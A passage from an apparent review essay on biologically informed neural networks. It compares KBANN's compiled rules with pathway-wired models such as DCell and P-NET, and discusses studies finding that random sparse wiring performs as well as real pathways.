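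Reading this knowledge back out still takes work. Avsec and colleagues changed each letter around one exon in turn and recorded how AlphaGenome's predictions changed, which highlighted familiar splicing patterns. This method is pedagogical, but it produces a map of important letters rather than a set of rules. Brixi and colleagues examined Evo 2 with sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that separate a model's internal activity into simpler features. They found features that correspond to the boundaries between exons and introns. KBANN doesn't require this search because it has a named unit for each type of boundary.

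These models are consistent with the explanation that data replaced rules, but computing power and network designs improved as well, so the effect of data can't be isolated. A direct test would be to train two copies of such a model, one with splice-site rules compiled in and one without. If KBANN's learning curves are a guide, the rules would matter most where data are missing. Evo 2's training data have one such gap because Brixi and colleagues deliberately left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The resulting model's likelihoods showed no correlation with how well mutated proteins from human viruses work.

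### Networks wired from known pathways

One part of the approach survived in biology, where researchers decide which units to connect using databases of pathways (groups of genes or proteins that work together). *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* (2026) describes DCell, from 2018, as a foundational example. DCell has units for the parts and processes of a yeast cell listed in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue, and uses the cell's genes to predict how well it will grow.

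P-NET, which *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* introduced in 2021, predicts whether a patient's prostate cancer has spread. *Knowledge-Informed Machine Learning for Cancer Diagnosis and Prognosis* explains how its designers wired it. Each gene has a unit with three inputs, for mutations, extra copies and deletions. Five layers of pathway units follow, connected according to the Reactome database. To enforce this wiring, P-NET multiplies each weight $W_{ij}$ by a fixed number $M_{ij}$, which is 1 if the database supports the connection and 0 if it does not:

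$$a_i = f\Big(\sum_j M_{ij}\,W_{ij}\,x_j + b_i\Big).$$

Where $M_{ij}$ is 0, the connection contributes nothing, however its weight changes during training. This leaves about 71,000 weights, compared with more than 270 million in a fully connected network with the same units.

P-NET retains less of the experts' knowledge than KBANN because it learns all its weights from data, but its connections are more strictly limited. Training cannot add a connection that the pathway database lacks, whereas in KBANN it can strengthen connections that the rules omitted. The structure of a pathway network is therefore a much stronger constraint than KBANN's structure, which did not help without the compiled weights.

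### Real pathways against random wiring

A pathway network may outperform a fully connected one because its pathways contain useful biology, or just because it has fewer weights to fit. Comparing it with a randomly wired network that has the same number of connections can separate these two explanations.

In 2023, *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects* used genetic data for inflammatory bowel disease to compare networks wired according to the KEGG pathway database with randomly wired networks that had the same number of connections and hidden units. The KEGG-based networks did no better. One possible reason is that the database is incomplete, since only a third of the genes in the data could be linked to a pathway.

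Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, repeated the test on 15 published models, including P-NET but not DCell. They replaced each unit's connections with the same number of random ones. In models that arrange genes as a graph or an image, they randomised the links or the genes assigned to each pathway instead. They then trained and tested both versions on 20 random 80/20 train-test splits of the data. The random versions used settings chosen for the originals, which, if anything, should have favoured the real pathways.

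The random version did significantly better in three of the 15 models (MPVNN, DeepKEGG and PathDNN), and the other 12 showed no significant difference. Caranzano and colleagues also tried 30 random wirings for each of five models and found that their original random wiring had not done unusually well by chance.

The three results favoring random wiring are less certain than they look, because the statistical tests treat results from the 20 training sets as independent when any two sets share about 80% of their samples. The lack of a significant difference in the other models does not prove that the two versions are equally good. More importantly, real pathways did not perform significantly better than random wiring in any of the 15 models.

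The number of connections suggested by biology gave no advantage either. In most cases, the pathway databases left out 97% to 99% of the possible connections. Caranzano and colleagues tested random networks with 60% to 99% of connections missing. The level set by the pathways performed significantly worse than the best level in two of five models and similarly in the other three. They compared the levels on the test data, so the best level's lead may be partly due to chance. They recommend choosing the level by experiment, like any other setting.

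Supporters of pathway networks often value them more for their explanations than for their accuracy. Caranzano and colleagues therefore compared which genes the networks treated as important when built with real pathways and with random ones. With real pathways, 21 of DeepKEGG's 100 most important features were known to be related to tumours, compared with 20 with random pathways. In PINNet, which detects Alzheimer's disease, genes already linked to the disease contributed significantly in both versions. The correlation between the two versions' rankings was 0.4 for PASNet and 0.56 for BINN, though these figures would be easier to judge alongside the correlations between two training runs with the same wiring. Still, picking out known disease genes does not show that a network's pathway units represent real biology, because a network with random pathways can pick out the same genes.

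*Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, a critical review from 2025, is more favourable to pathway networks, finding them about as accurate as fully connected ones with far fewer connections. It also describes a method that removed up to 90% of the genes from DrugCell, a DCell-like model, and improved its accuracy. But the smaller size is not evidence that the biological wiring helps, because the random networks in the random-wiring test are just as small. The review adds that pathway networks contain redundant routes, so their weights can vary and make explanations less reliable. Of the studies it covers, 54 compared their network with an ordinary one, but only 22 compared it with other biologically informed designs.

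*Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* defends the approach and cites an early study in which networks with sparse, biologically based connections outperformed fully connected ones on single-cell data. That advantage could come from sparsity rather than biological knowledge, unless sparse networks with random connections do worse.

Caranzano and colleagues leave open the possibility that better pathway data would help. Current databases omit many genes and describe pathways as fixed, although real ones change with the state of the cell and the course of a disease. The researchers suggest testing organisms with simpler regulatory networks, such as bacteria.

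If pathway networks work as KBANN did, they should suit the small data sets common in medicine. *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance* (2025) tested this with P-NET by adding artificial signals of known strength to data. Even with its pathway wiring, P-NET had trouble finding the signals when samples were few, the signal was weak or most feature values were zero. Signals that depended on combinations of features required even more data.

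These findings do not contradict KBANN's results, because a pathway database contains weaker knowledge than a rule. It may list 100 genes in a pathway without specifying how many must be active or which suppress the others. KBANN's promoter rules specify a letter for each position and a threshold for the whole pattern, and Ortega found those patterns informative even without a network. A random control for testing such rules would have to scramble the weights and biases as well as the connections.
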